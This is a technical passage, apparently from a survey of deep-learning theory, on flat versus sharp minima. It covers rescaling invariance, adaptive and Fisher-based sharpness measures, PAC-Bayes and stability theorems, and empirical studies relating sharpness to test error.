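By the chain rule, this rescaling divides the Hessian's entries for the first layer by α², multiplies those for the second layer by α², and leaves the mixed entries unchanged. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, it has at least one positive diagonal entry, γ. If γ belongs to the first layer, it becomes γ/α² after rescaling. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so a small enough α makes the sharpness exceed any chosen number, and the trace grows with it. If γ belongs to the second layer,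 a large enough α does the same.

In a network with several layers, rescaling can make nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, so even a measure of flatness that ignores a few large eigenvalues can be changed by rescaling. The number of exceptions is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

Worst-case loss rise fails for a similar reason. If we shrink the first layer until its length is ρ and enlarge the second to compensate, the ball of radius ρ around the weights contains a point where the first layer is zero and the output does not depend on the input. Basin volume fails because it is infinite at every such minimum. In the two-weight network with positive weights, the excess loss is below 0.005 wherever ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip has width 0.2/a at a given a, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2·log A, which grows without limit as A increases.

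Dinh and colleagues add that a change of coordinates can distort flatness just as much. Their example is weight normalisation, which writes a weight vector as a length s times a direction v/|v|. Changing the length of v doesn't change the function, but a shorter v makes the minimum sharper with respect to v and a longer v makes it flatter, in both cases without limit.

The argument shows that a network can generalise without a small raw Hessian, but not that sharpness and test error are unrelated among the minima that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues conclude only that flatness needs a more careful definition. They found no such problem with a version of worst-case sharpness computed by searching only a random subspace.

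Layer rescaling can raise sharpness without limit but can lower it only so far. The sharpness a² + b² of the two-weight network is never below 2|ab|, so no rescaling takes it below 2 when the slope is 1. A low sharpness therefore guarantees a small slope, but a network with any slope can have a high sharpness. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, further weakens the argument from rescaling. *Flatness After All?* points out that rescaling changes this penalty without changing the function. The squared length is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so training with weight decay would not stay at the second point.

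### Scaling the perturbation to the weights

*ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the elementwise form that Andriushchenko and colleagues use, the average-case measure is

average of L(w + ρ|w|δ) − L(w),

where each weight has its own δ, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The worst-case measure takes the maximum over all vectors δ of length at most 1. At a minimum and for small ρ, they equal ½ρ² times the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, diag(|w|)·H·diag(|w|).

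If each perturbation is proportional to its weight, a rescaling that multiplies a weight by c also multiplies its perturbation by c, so the perturbed networks compute the same functions. For example, adding 10% to both a and b gives a slope ab of 1.21 from either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The measure therefore does not change under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function, including rescalings in ReLU and normalisation layers and moving a constant factor between the query and key weights of an attention layer. It can change if the query weights are multiplied by a general invertible matrix and the key weights are adjusted to undo this, because that mixes weights together.

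Adaptive sharpness also depends on how confident a classifier is. If a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its final scores by 10 does not change its decisions but brings both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness closer to zero. The usual remedy is to divide the scores for each input by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss.

The radius ρ also affects the measurement. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* divides the average rise by ρ², and the result tends to half the adaptive trace as ρ shrinks. In the two-weight example, the result is 1 + ρ²/2, which is 1.125 at a radius of 0.5, compared with a limit of 1. The difference can be much larger in real networks, and the paper finds that the choice of radius usually affects agreement with test results more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue.

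### Relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, measure a single layer. Let φ be the features that enter the layer and w its weight matrix. Changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ has the same effect on the output as changing the weights from w to w + wA, so robustness to small changes in the features becomes flatness in the weights. Averaging over random matrices A leads to

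relative flatness = Σ (w_s·w_t) · trace(H_st),

summed over all pairs of rows s and t of w, where H_st holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those two rows. Despite its name, a smaller value means a flatter minimum. In linear regression, the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so the measure is proportional to their squared length, which is the penalty in ridge regression.

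Working with one layer reduces the computation, though the measure still needs a trace for every pair of rows. Petzka and colleagues state that the measure is unchanged by rescaling whole layers or individual neurons. For individual neurons, this is true of those that the measured layer feeds into, but not of those that feed it. For example, an output layer with weights (1, 1), hidden values (1, 1) and squared error has a relative flatness of (1 + 1)·(1 + 1) = 4. Multiplying the first hidden value by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes the measure to 1.01·101, about 102.

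The Fisher-Rao norm is θᵀFθ, the squared length of the whole weight vector under the Fisher metric. It takes little compute because it needs only the product of the weights with the gradient of the output. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that the norm is invariant only in architectures that meet its assumptions. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, so for squared error the Fisher-Rao norm is L² times the average squared output. In this case it measures the function's size and contains no information about the loss around the minimum.

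*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) instead measures how equal the Hessian's eigenvalues are. It divides them by their sum and computes the Rényi entropy of the resulting shares. Multiplying all eigenvalues by the same number leaves this entropy unchanged, but rescaling a single unit can still change it because the eigenvalues do not all change by the same factor. Suppose a network has two separate copies of the two-weight unit, each with eigenvalue 2. Moving one copy to (10, 0.1) changes the eigenvalue shares from 50% and 50% to 2% and 98%, and the entropy of order 2 drops from 0.69 to 0.04.

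### Measuring against the output distribution

All the repairs so far fail under non-linear changes of coordinates. Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, use the distribution as the ruler. Their information-geometric sharpness is the average over training examples of

gᵢᵀ F† gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and F† is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher matrix. A change of coordinates alters gᵢ and F in ways that cancel, and so does any smooth, locally invertible move of the weights that preserves the function. When Jang and colleagues applied several non-linear coordinate changes to a trained network, their measure stayed constant, while the Hessian trace, the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness all changed by large factors. The cost is the main drawback, since the Fisher matrix is as large as the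 Hessian and the measure needs its pseudo-inverse.

The method of Kristiadi and colleagues, described earlier, multiplies the Hessian H by the inverse of a metric G. The product's eigenvalues, trace and determinant are the same in all coordinates, but the method leaves the choice of G open. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher matrix F as G and measure sharpness by the trace of F⁻¹H, which they call Riemannian sharpness.

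The table applies these measures to the two-weight minima, first with a and b as the weights and then with their logarithms. The Fisher matrix has no inverse here, so the last row uses the pseudo-inverse.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Same two points, with log a and log b as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 2 and 2 |
| Trace of the adaptive Hessian | 2 | 2 | 0 and 10.6 |
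| Relative flatness of either layer | 1 | 1 | 0 and 5.3 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Information-geometric sharpness | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Trace of F†H | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

Adaptive sharpness, relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm are all unaffected by the rescaling. But they use the numerical size of the weights, so they change when the coordinates do. For example, a weight of 1 becomes 0 in logarithmic coordinates.

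### Why full Fisher normalisation leaves only the rank

The trace of F†H passes every invariance test, but it may contain no information about the minimum. If the Fisher matrix F is computed from the training inputs and the network fits the training data exactly under squared error, the second part of the Hessian H vanishes and H equals F, as *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (2019) notes.

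The product F†F has eigenvalue 1 along every eigenvector of F with a non-zero eigenvalue, and 0 along the others. Its largest eigenvalue is therefore always 1, and its trace is the rank of F. For a regression network with a million weights, one output and 1,000 training examples whose gradients are linearly independent, the trace is 1,000 at every exact fit, whether the network predicts new data well or badly.

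Ahmed and colleagues assume zero training loss and an invertible Fisher matrix. If the Hessian then equals the Fisher matrix, their measure has the same value at every minimum, the number of weights.

The argument is weaker for cross-entropy loss but still applies. A classifier never reaches zero loss, and as its predictions become certain, the Fisher matrix shrinks along with the residuals. If the two-weight network outputs log-odds of 5 for the correct answer, with equal weights and x = 1, its probability is 0.993 and the trace of F†H is 0.90. At log-odds of 10 the trace is 0.95, so it approaches the rank of F, which is 1 here, only slowly.

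Ahmed and colleagues found that the measure rose from 388 to 71,656 on handwritten digits as the batch size increased from 32 to 512. But they kept only the diagonals of the Hessian and Fisher matrices and added a damping constant to the Fisher entries. Over the same runs, the ordinary Hessian trace rose from 0.8 to 143.7. The measure therefore stayed close to 500 times the ordinary trace, and the Fisher matrix hardly affected the comparison.

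They acknowledge that their estimator is only approximately invariant and attribute this to recomputing the Fisher matrix after a rescaling, but damping is a more likely cause. Rescaling multiplies corresponding diagonal entries of F and H by the same factor, so their undamped ratios do not change. In the two-weight network, the undamped diagonal version gives 2 at both minima. With damping of 0.01, it gives 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

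Information-geometric sharpness doesn't reduce to the rank, because its gradients use the real labels. But if the gradients of the scores are linearly independent across training examples, as is common when the weights far outnumber the examples, the Fisher matrix also cancels here. The measure becomes the sum over examples of 1/pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of example i. This sum depends only on the training losses and goes to zero as they do.

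### Measures that can still rank exact fits

A measure can avoid this cancellation only if it uses a metric other than the training-set Fisher matrix. In the earlier problem, which has one training example with features (1, 2) and label 1, any slopes with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit the example exactly. To show the effect of the metric, the table compares three of these fits, treating the slopes as the only weights.

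| Measure | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of F†H, training input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher-Rao norm, training input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the adaptive Hessian | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Relative flatness | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Fisher-Rao norm, population inputs | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The population inputs here have variances 1 and 4, as before. Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness can separate the fits because both use the size of the weights, but they give different answers about which fit is flattest. Under adaptive sharpness it is (0.5, 0.25), where both features contribute equally to the prediction. Under relative flatness it is (0.2, 0.4), which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Choosing a flatness measure therefore means choosing which functions count as simple. The Fisher-Rao norm also separates the fits if it is computed on population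 inputs, because it then measures the size of outputs that training did not determine.

*Flatness After All?* measures flatness using the fixed metric given by weight decay. Its measure, the soft rank, is the trace of H(H + λI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. Each eigenvalue e of H contributes e/(e + λ), which is close to 1 when e is much larger than λ and close to 0 when e is much smaller. The soft rank therefore cannot exceed the rank of H, however much rescaling sharpens the minimum.

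If each slope in the example is the product of two equal weights, the Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue, which is 3.6, 4.0 and 3.0 at the three fits. With weight decay λ = 1, the soft ranks are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.75. With λ = 0.01, they are all between 0.996 and 0.998, because the soft rank tends to the ordinary rank, here 1, as λ goes to zero. The soft rank therefore distinguishes minima only through eigenvalues that are not large compared with the weight decay.

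Computing the soft rank exactly requires the full Fisher matrix, so *Flatness After All?* also tests an approximation called KFAC. KFAC ignores interactions between layers and writes each layer's part of the matrix as a product of two small matrices. The paper proves that ignoring these interactions never lowers the soft rank.

Curvature measured relative to the full Fisher matrix F can also distinguish exact fits if F is computed from population data. The network a·tanh(bx) fits the single example x = 1, y = 0.5 with (a, b) = (1.08, 0.5) and with (0.52, 2). If F is computed from the training input, the trace of F†H is 1 at both fits. If F is averaged over a population with equal numbers of the inputs 1, 2 and 3, while H still comes from the training example, the trace is 2.04 at the first fit and 3.00 at the second. At the second fit, tanh(2x) has almost levelled off by x = 2, so changing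 b affects the prediction at the training input but barely affects the predictions at the other two inputs.

This works only if the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are computed from different data. *Flatness After All?* proves that the two matrices also coincide on the whole population if the model's probabilities are calibrated and its errors and uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. The ratio then equals the rank again.

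The population Fisher matrix requires a lot of memory as well as extra unlabelled inputs. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) points out that when the matrix is estimated from n inputs with C classes, its non-zero eigenvalues can be computed from a much smaller matrix with nC rows, and that they approach the population values as n grows. For 50,000 images and ten classes, even the smaller matrix has 500,000 rows and takes about a terabyte to store in single precision.

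## Why might flat minima generalise, and what has been proved?

Rescaling changes sharpness without changing a network's predictions, so every argument that links flatness to generalisation also relies on something else, such as the size of the weights, the distribution of the inputs, or a comparison with the flattest fit available.

### Fewer bits per weight

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a flat minimum corresponds to a simpler model. According to Ahmed and colleagues, their argument uses minimum description length, a version of Occam's razor that measures simplicity by code length. The code describes both the weights and the remaining errors, and a model with a short code is less able to fit chance features of the training sample.

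Curvature matters because it affects how coarsely we can round the weights. Suppose we store a weight on a grid with spacing s, and the loss has curvature h in that weight. Rounding moves the weight by up to s/2 in either direction and raises the loss by hs²/24 on average. For the same average rise in loss, a curvature 100 times smaller allows a grid ten times as coarse, which saves about 3.3 bits.

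Rescaling changes the number of bits needed for the weights less than it changes sharpness. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network means the grid for a can be ten times coarser, but the grid for b must be ten times finer. If each weight has its own grid over the same range, the total number of bits stays the same. If both weights share one grid, (10, 0.1) needs about 2.8 more bits per weight.

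Sun and Nielsen start from an older formula for the code length of a model with D parameters and N observations:

−log p(data | fitted weights) + (D/2)·log(N/2π) + log ∫√det F dθ + ½·log(det J/det F).

F is the Fisher matrix and J is the observed information per observation. The last term penalises a fit that depends on very precise weights. It compares two matrices that change together under a change of coordinates. But for neural networks, the integral may diverge and the determinant of F is usually zero, so Sun and Nielsen replaced the formula with the one described earlier.

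### A guarantee for noisy weights

PAC-Bayes theorems give a guarantee for networks with random weights. Choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and a distribution Q afterwards. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. (Careful versions add about log(2√n) inside the root, which barely changes the numbers below.)

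Let Q be a normal distribution around the trained weights w, with standard deviation σ for every weight, and let P be the same distribution centred at zero. The divergence is then |w|²/(2σ²). Near a minimum with Hessian H, the noise raises the training loss by about σ²/2 times the trace of H. The test loss of the noisy network therefore exceeds the training loss at w by at most about

(σ²/2)·trace(H) + √((|w|²/(2σ²) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

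More noise makes the complexity term smaller and the loss term larger. Noise raises the loss less at a flat minimum, so the guarantee there is better. The table uses n = 50,000, 95% confidence, a squared norm of 100 and a trace of 10.

| σ | Complexity term | Loss cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.447 | 0.013 | 0.460 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.050 | 0.274 |
| 0.13 | 0.172 | 0.085 | 0.257 |
| 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 0.312 |

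Ignoring the small log(1/δ) term, the best σ gives a total of 1.5·(|w|²·trace(H)/(4n))^(1/3). (Strictly, we must fix σ in advance or accept a slightly looser bound for trying several values.) Reducing the trace from 10 to 1 lowers the best total from 0.26 to 0.12. But with a trace of 10 and a squared norm of 10,000, the total is 1.19, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Large networks easily have squared norms of that size. Ahmed and colleagues cite 2017 work by Dziugaite and Roy that obtained useful bounds on handwritten digits by optimising the bound directly.

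The guarantee also covers only the noisy network. To extend it to the trained network, Ahmed and colleagues add the increase in loss caused by the noise a second time, assuming that the test loss is as flat around w as the training loss.

### What rescaling does to the guarantee

The bound depends on the norm and the trace, and both change when we rescale layers. For the two-weight network with noise-free labels, the loss capped at 1 and n = 50,000, the best bound is about 0.04 at (1, 1), where the squared norm and the trace are both 2. At (10, 0.1), where they are both 100.01, the bound is about 0.55. Both are valid upper limits, but the second is far too pessimistic.

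Scaling the noise in proportion to the size of each weight, as in adaptive sharpness, would make the increase in loss invariant to rescalings that preserve the network's function. The complexity term would still change under these rescalings, because the prior P cannot depend on the trained weights.

Ahmed and colleagues try to replace the trace with their sharpness relative to the Fisher matrix, but their derivation contains an error. They allow Q and P to have different variances. If x is the ratio of Q's variance to P's, each weight adds ½(x − 1 − log x) to the divergence, which they bound by ½x. At x = 0.01 the true value is 1.81, but their bound is 0.005. Their final formula also has sharpness in the denominator, so it gives sharper minima a better guarantee, which contradicts their stated conclusion.

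A simpler fix is to use whichever rescaled version of a network has the lowest bound. For the two-weight network, this is always the version with weights of equal size. The question is then whether a bad network can be as flat as a good one after each is rescaled this way.

### Flat basins are easier to hit

A random search finds wide basins more often than narrow ones because they occupy more volume. In a quadratic basin, the volume of weights with a loss below some threshold is proportional to det(H)^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian of the loss. If ten of a basin's curvatures are four times as large as another's and the rest are equal, its volume is 1,024 times smaller. The same factor appears in the theory of mini-batch noise that Zhou and colleagues tested on language models. Ahmed and colleagues rewrite this factor as a preference for low sharpness relative to the Fisher matrix, although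 they acknowledge that the volume depends only on the Hessian.

This argument can explain why training ends in flat basins, but not why the networks found there predict well. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a reason to expect good predictions that doesn't depend on flatness or on any particular optimiser. They study a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data in a ReLU network of width W and depth D. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data.

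1. Suppose a weight vector gives wrong predictions on a fraction t of new inputs. The chance that it fits n independent examples is at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). Bad weight vectors that fit the data therefore occupy a tiny share of the weight space.
2. The large network can contain a copy of the small one. Roughly wWD weights must stay near set values, and the others, out of about W²D, can vary freely. Good weight vectors therefore occupy a much larger share than one might expect.
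3. Once n is large enough, the good share is far larger than the bad one, and a random choice almost always lands in it.

The resulting error rate is wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the network has about 10 million weights. The factor d appears because the small network must keep computing nearly the same function when its weights change slightly, which is a kind of flatness.

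The theorem allows some labels to be wrong. If a fraction ε of them is wrong, the error is about Wε for suitably deep networks, so the bound is useful only if ε is well below 1/W. No one can run this learner on a real network, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent behaves like it.

### Stable minima with one input

Theorems about gradient descent itself start from the stability limit of 2/η on the sharpness. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, consider a network with one input, one hidden ReLU layer of any width, and squared error. Such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces, and its slope changes at each join. They prove that at any stable minimum

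∫|f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + M·√(2L),

where L is the training loss and the inputs lie between −M and M, with M at least 1. The left side adds up the changes in slope, each weighted by g(x). The proof shows that the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian is at least 1 plus twice this sum. The M·√(2L) term covers the rest of the Hessian.

The weight g(x) depends on how much data lies on each side of x. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5 and almost no training loss, the limit is 1.5. The slope at a single join can therefore change by at most about 11 at the centre, but by up to about 8,700 at 0.9. Stability keeps the function smooth in the middle of the data but hardly constrains it near the edges.

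This limits when gradient descent can fit noise exactly. If n evenly spaced examples have random labels with standard deviation s, any function that passes through all of them has a weighted sum of at least order s·n². Gradient descent can settle on such a function only if its learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, however wide the network is.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that the generalisation gap shrinks as n^(−2/5) on an interval inside the range of the data. For evenly spread inputs, this interval can be the middle two thirds of the range. If the true function also has a limited total change in slope, the network's squared error against that function shrinks as n^(−4/5) on the same interval. This is nearly the best possible rate, and it is faster than n^(−2/3), the best rate that any kernel method, including a linearised network, can guarantee.

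The second result has more assumptions. The weights must be bounded, the noise must be Gaussian, and the trained network must fit the training data at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues observed the last condition in their experiments but did not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution that meets it.

### Neural shattering with many inputs

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the analysis of networks with one hidden ReLU layer to d inputs, drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1. Each hidden unit responds only on one side of a flat boundary at distance |t| from the centre. Stability limits a total to which each unit contributes the product of its input and output weight sizes, multiplied by roughly (1 − |t|)^(d+2). Units that respond only near the surface of the ball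 add very little to this total, especially in high dimensions, so stability barely limits their weights.

The generalisation gap of stable minima still goes to zero as n grows. The proved upper bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2d+2)), and no method of estimating the test loss can guarantee better than n^(−2/(d+1)) over all stable minima. For networks with small weights, such as those that weight decay favours, the gap shrinks as about n^(−1/4) in any dimension. Halving the small-weight bound takes 16 times as much data. Halving the lower bound for stable minima takes about 45 times as much with 10 inputs and about 10¹⁵ times as much with 100. (With seven inputs or fewer, the lower bound does not shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4), so it does not separate the two cases.)

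The lower bound comes from a family of functions that are stable but almost impossible to learn:

1. Take a ReLU unit that responds only on a thin cap at the surface of the ball, of depth ε². Scale it up by 1/ε² so that its output reaches 1 at the tip.
2. The cost of this unit under the stability limit is about ε^(2d+2), which is tiny. Without the weighting, its cost would be 1/ε².
3. About ε^(−(d−1)) such caps fit on the surface without overlapping. The total cost of one unit for each cap is about ε^(d+3), still below 1.
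4. Give each unit a plus or minus sign at random. Each cap holds a fraction of about ε^(d+1) of the data. If n is about 1/ε^(d+1) and the noise has variance 1, each cap holds around one noisy example, too few to reveal its sign.
5. All the caps together cover a fraction of about ε² of the data. Any method therefore makes an average squared error of that order, which is n^(−2/(d+1)).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.5, and ignoring constants, there are about 512 caps. Together they add about 0.0001 to the quantity that stability limits and about 2,000 to the unweighted measure. Stability therefore allows these functions, although a limit on the norm would exclude them.

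Training can produce the same pattern, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with noise of variance 1 in the labels. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit responded to at most 10% of the examples but kept large weights. The squared error against the true function was 1.105, about the variance of the noise, so the network had memorised the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, all the units stayed active and the error was 0.055. Both learning rate and weight decay changed between the runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

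### Inputs that are hard to isolate

Data spread evenly through a ball are an unusual case. In a follow-up, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) study how the result depends on where the inputs lie. They define the depth of a point as the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through it can leave on one side. A unit whose boundary passes through a deep region responds to many examples, so stability constrains it strongly.

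When the training inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, they all have depth zero, and a single unit can isolate each one. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most n units can then fit n examples exactly, for any labels between −B and B, with a sharpness of at most 1 + (B² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003. A network that memorises the data can therefore be stable at any learning rate up to about 1.99, so the stability limit gives no guarantee about test error in this setting.

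Results are much better for low-dimensional data. If the inputs lie on a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the larger space. In experiments with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, a network trained on data from a sphere had a final error of 1.02 against the true function, while one trained on data from 20 lines had a final error of 0.07.

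Real data only approximate such structure, but some of the benefit seems to remain. With 30,000 examples labelled by the same function, a network quickly fitted the noise when the inputs were Gaussian, but did not fit it for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were images of handwritten digits. The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error.

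### The flattest exact fits

Stability only requires the sharpness to stay below a limit. The results are stronger for the flattest of all the weight vectors that fit the data. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study an unknown matrix of low rank r, which means that every column is a linear combination of the same r columns. The data are m linear combinations of the matrix's entries, with known random Gaussian coefficients. The model is a product LRᵀ of two weight matrices, which may have far more than r columns.

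Here, a fit is flat if it has the smallest Hessian trace among all exact fits, with the trace scaled to allow for matrices that are not square. If the number of measurements m is at least a constant times the rank r of the unknown matrix times its larger dimension, then with high probability every flat fit recovers the matrix exactly. Enlarging the factors L and R does not change this requirement.

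The reason is a matrix version of the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|. If the data include every entry of the matrix, the scaled trace is twice the sum of the squared entries of L and R. Its minimum over all factorisations of a given product is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values, a standard penalty that favours low rank. With random measurements, the trace gives a slightly distorted version of this penalty. Flat fits then differ from fits with the smallest norm, but both recover the matrix. The minimum is over all factorisations, so rescaling cannot affect the answer.

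Ding and colleagues extend the result to a network with squared activations, fixed output weights and Gaussian inputs. When the data are randomly selected entries of the matrix, they prove only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggest that recovery is exact. They do not prove that gradient descent finds the flattest fit.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (*Flatness and Generalization*, 2026) apply the same idea to networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and activations such as ReLU. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space. They calculate the lowest trace that rescaling can reach. For a ReLU network whose incoming weight vectors have length 1, it is about √d times the sum of the absolute output weights. This sum is also a measure of the network's norm.

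One theorem shows that some exact fits whose hidden weights point in the wrong directions cannot come close to the minimum trace, no matter how we rescale them. For ReLU, their trace is at least about √n times the minimum. A second theorem shows that if the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction of the input, and label noise and approximation error are small, then every fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum predicts new data well.

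Vardhan and colleagues discuss two counterexamples by other researchers in which some of the flattest fits generalise badly. In both, each input coordinate takes only two possible values. Vardhan and colleagues argue that such failures are unlikely with Gaussian inputs.

Their stated sample size, n = d examples with d inputs each, is too small for that argument because it allows an extreme form of neural shattering. With exactly d Gaussian examples, we can give each example its own ReLU unit, which responds to no other example. After the best rescaling, the trace of this network is 2√d times the average absolute label. If the true function is a single ReLU unit with weights of length 1, the average label is about 0.4, so the trace is about 0.8√d. The true network's trace is about √d, so the memorising network is slightly flatter, although it predicts new data very badly.

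When there are several times as many examples as input dimensions, a ReLU unit without a bias can no longer isolate a single example, so this counterexample disappears. Ding and colleagues require a sample of this kind, whose size is a large enough multiple of the input dimension.

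## How well does flatness predict test error?

The theorems that link flatness to generalisation cover small models under strict assumptions. For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train many networks, measure the flatness of each and compare it with the error on new data. The results depend heavily on what differs between the networks, such as the batch size, the amount of data or the regularisation (additions to training meant to improve performance on new data).

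### Large and small batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, proposed that networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data because they had converged to sharp minima. They trained six networks with the Adam optimiser, using batches of 256 examples or 10% of the training data. They repeated each run from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving.

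Keskar et al. (2017) measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. Each weight w could move by up to 0.001·(|w| + 1). They reported the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the final weights. If that loss is near zero, a sharpness of 707 means that the loss can rise by about 7 inside the box.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
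|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large-batch minimum was sharper and less accurate. But the increase in sharpness did not predict the size of the drop in accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold for the handwritten digits, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and ninefold for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

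Keskar and colleagues argued that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this. They tried three remedies, including training on randomly altered copies of the images (data augmentation). The remedies narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) re-examined these observations, including the report that the gap remained even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the 2017 paper argued that large-batch training makes too few weight updates, and that adapting their number removes the gap completely. On CIFAR-10, for example, one pass through the 50,000 training images gives about 195 updates with batches of 256 and 10 with batches of 5,000. So networks trained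 with large batches need not generalise badly, but this doesn't settle whether sharpness and test error are related.

### Ranking many networks at once

Later studies varied many training settings together. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation in 2020, across a large set of small image classifiers. In the same year, Dziugaite and colleagues objected that a measure can do well on average in such a study even if it fails whenever one particular setting changes. They argued for checking that a measure works under each kind of change.

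Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation to the size of the weight, on larger and more recent models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs in which the sharper network has the higher error minus the share in which it has the lower error. A correlation of 0.30, for example, means the sharper network has the higher error in 65% of pairs.

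They examined three collections of transformers:

- **Trained from scratch.** For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. Without the correction for classifier confidence described earlier, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.
- **Fine-tuned with different settings.** For 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset, sharpness did not predict error on ImageNet. On shifted test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, the flatter models did consistently worse.
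- **Fine-tuned with different random seeds.** For 50 copies of the language model BERT, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one of the shifted test sets, error varied from 45% to 95%, so there were large differences for a useful measure to detect.

### Confounding by the learning rate

To find out why sharpness predicted so little, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, the image augmentation and two other settings, and kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets with the same augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, the correlation was −0.68 with one version.

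Sharpness tended to fall as the learning rate η rose, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. This resembles the limit of 2/η on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, although the theory behind that limit does not cover adaptive sharpness. Sharpness therefore partly reflects the learning rate, and it can correlate positively or negatively with test error, depending on whether higher learning rates reduce test error.

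High learning rates tend to produce flatter networks, so flatter networks appear better or worse depending on whether high learning rates help. They often help ResNets trained from scratch. When CLIP is fine-tuned, however, they can overwrite features it learned from its larger pretraining dataset, which lowers accuracy on images that differ from the fine-tuning data.

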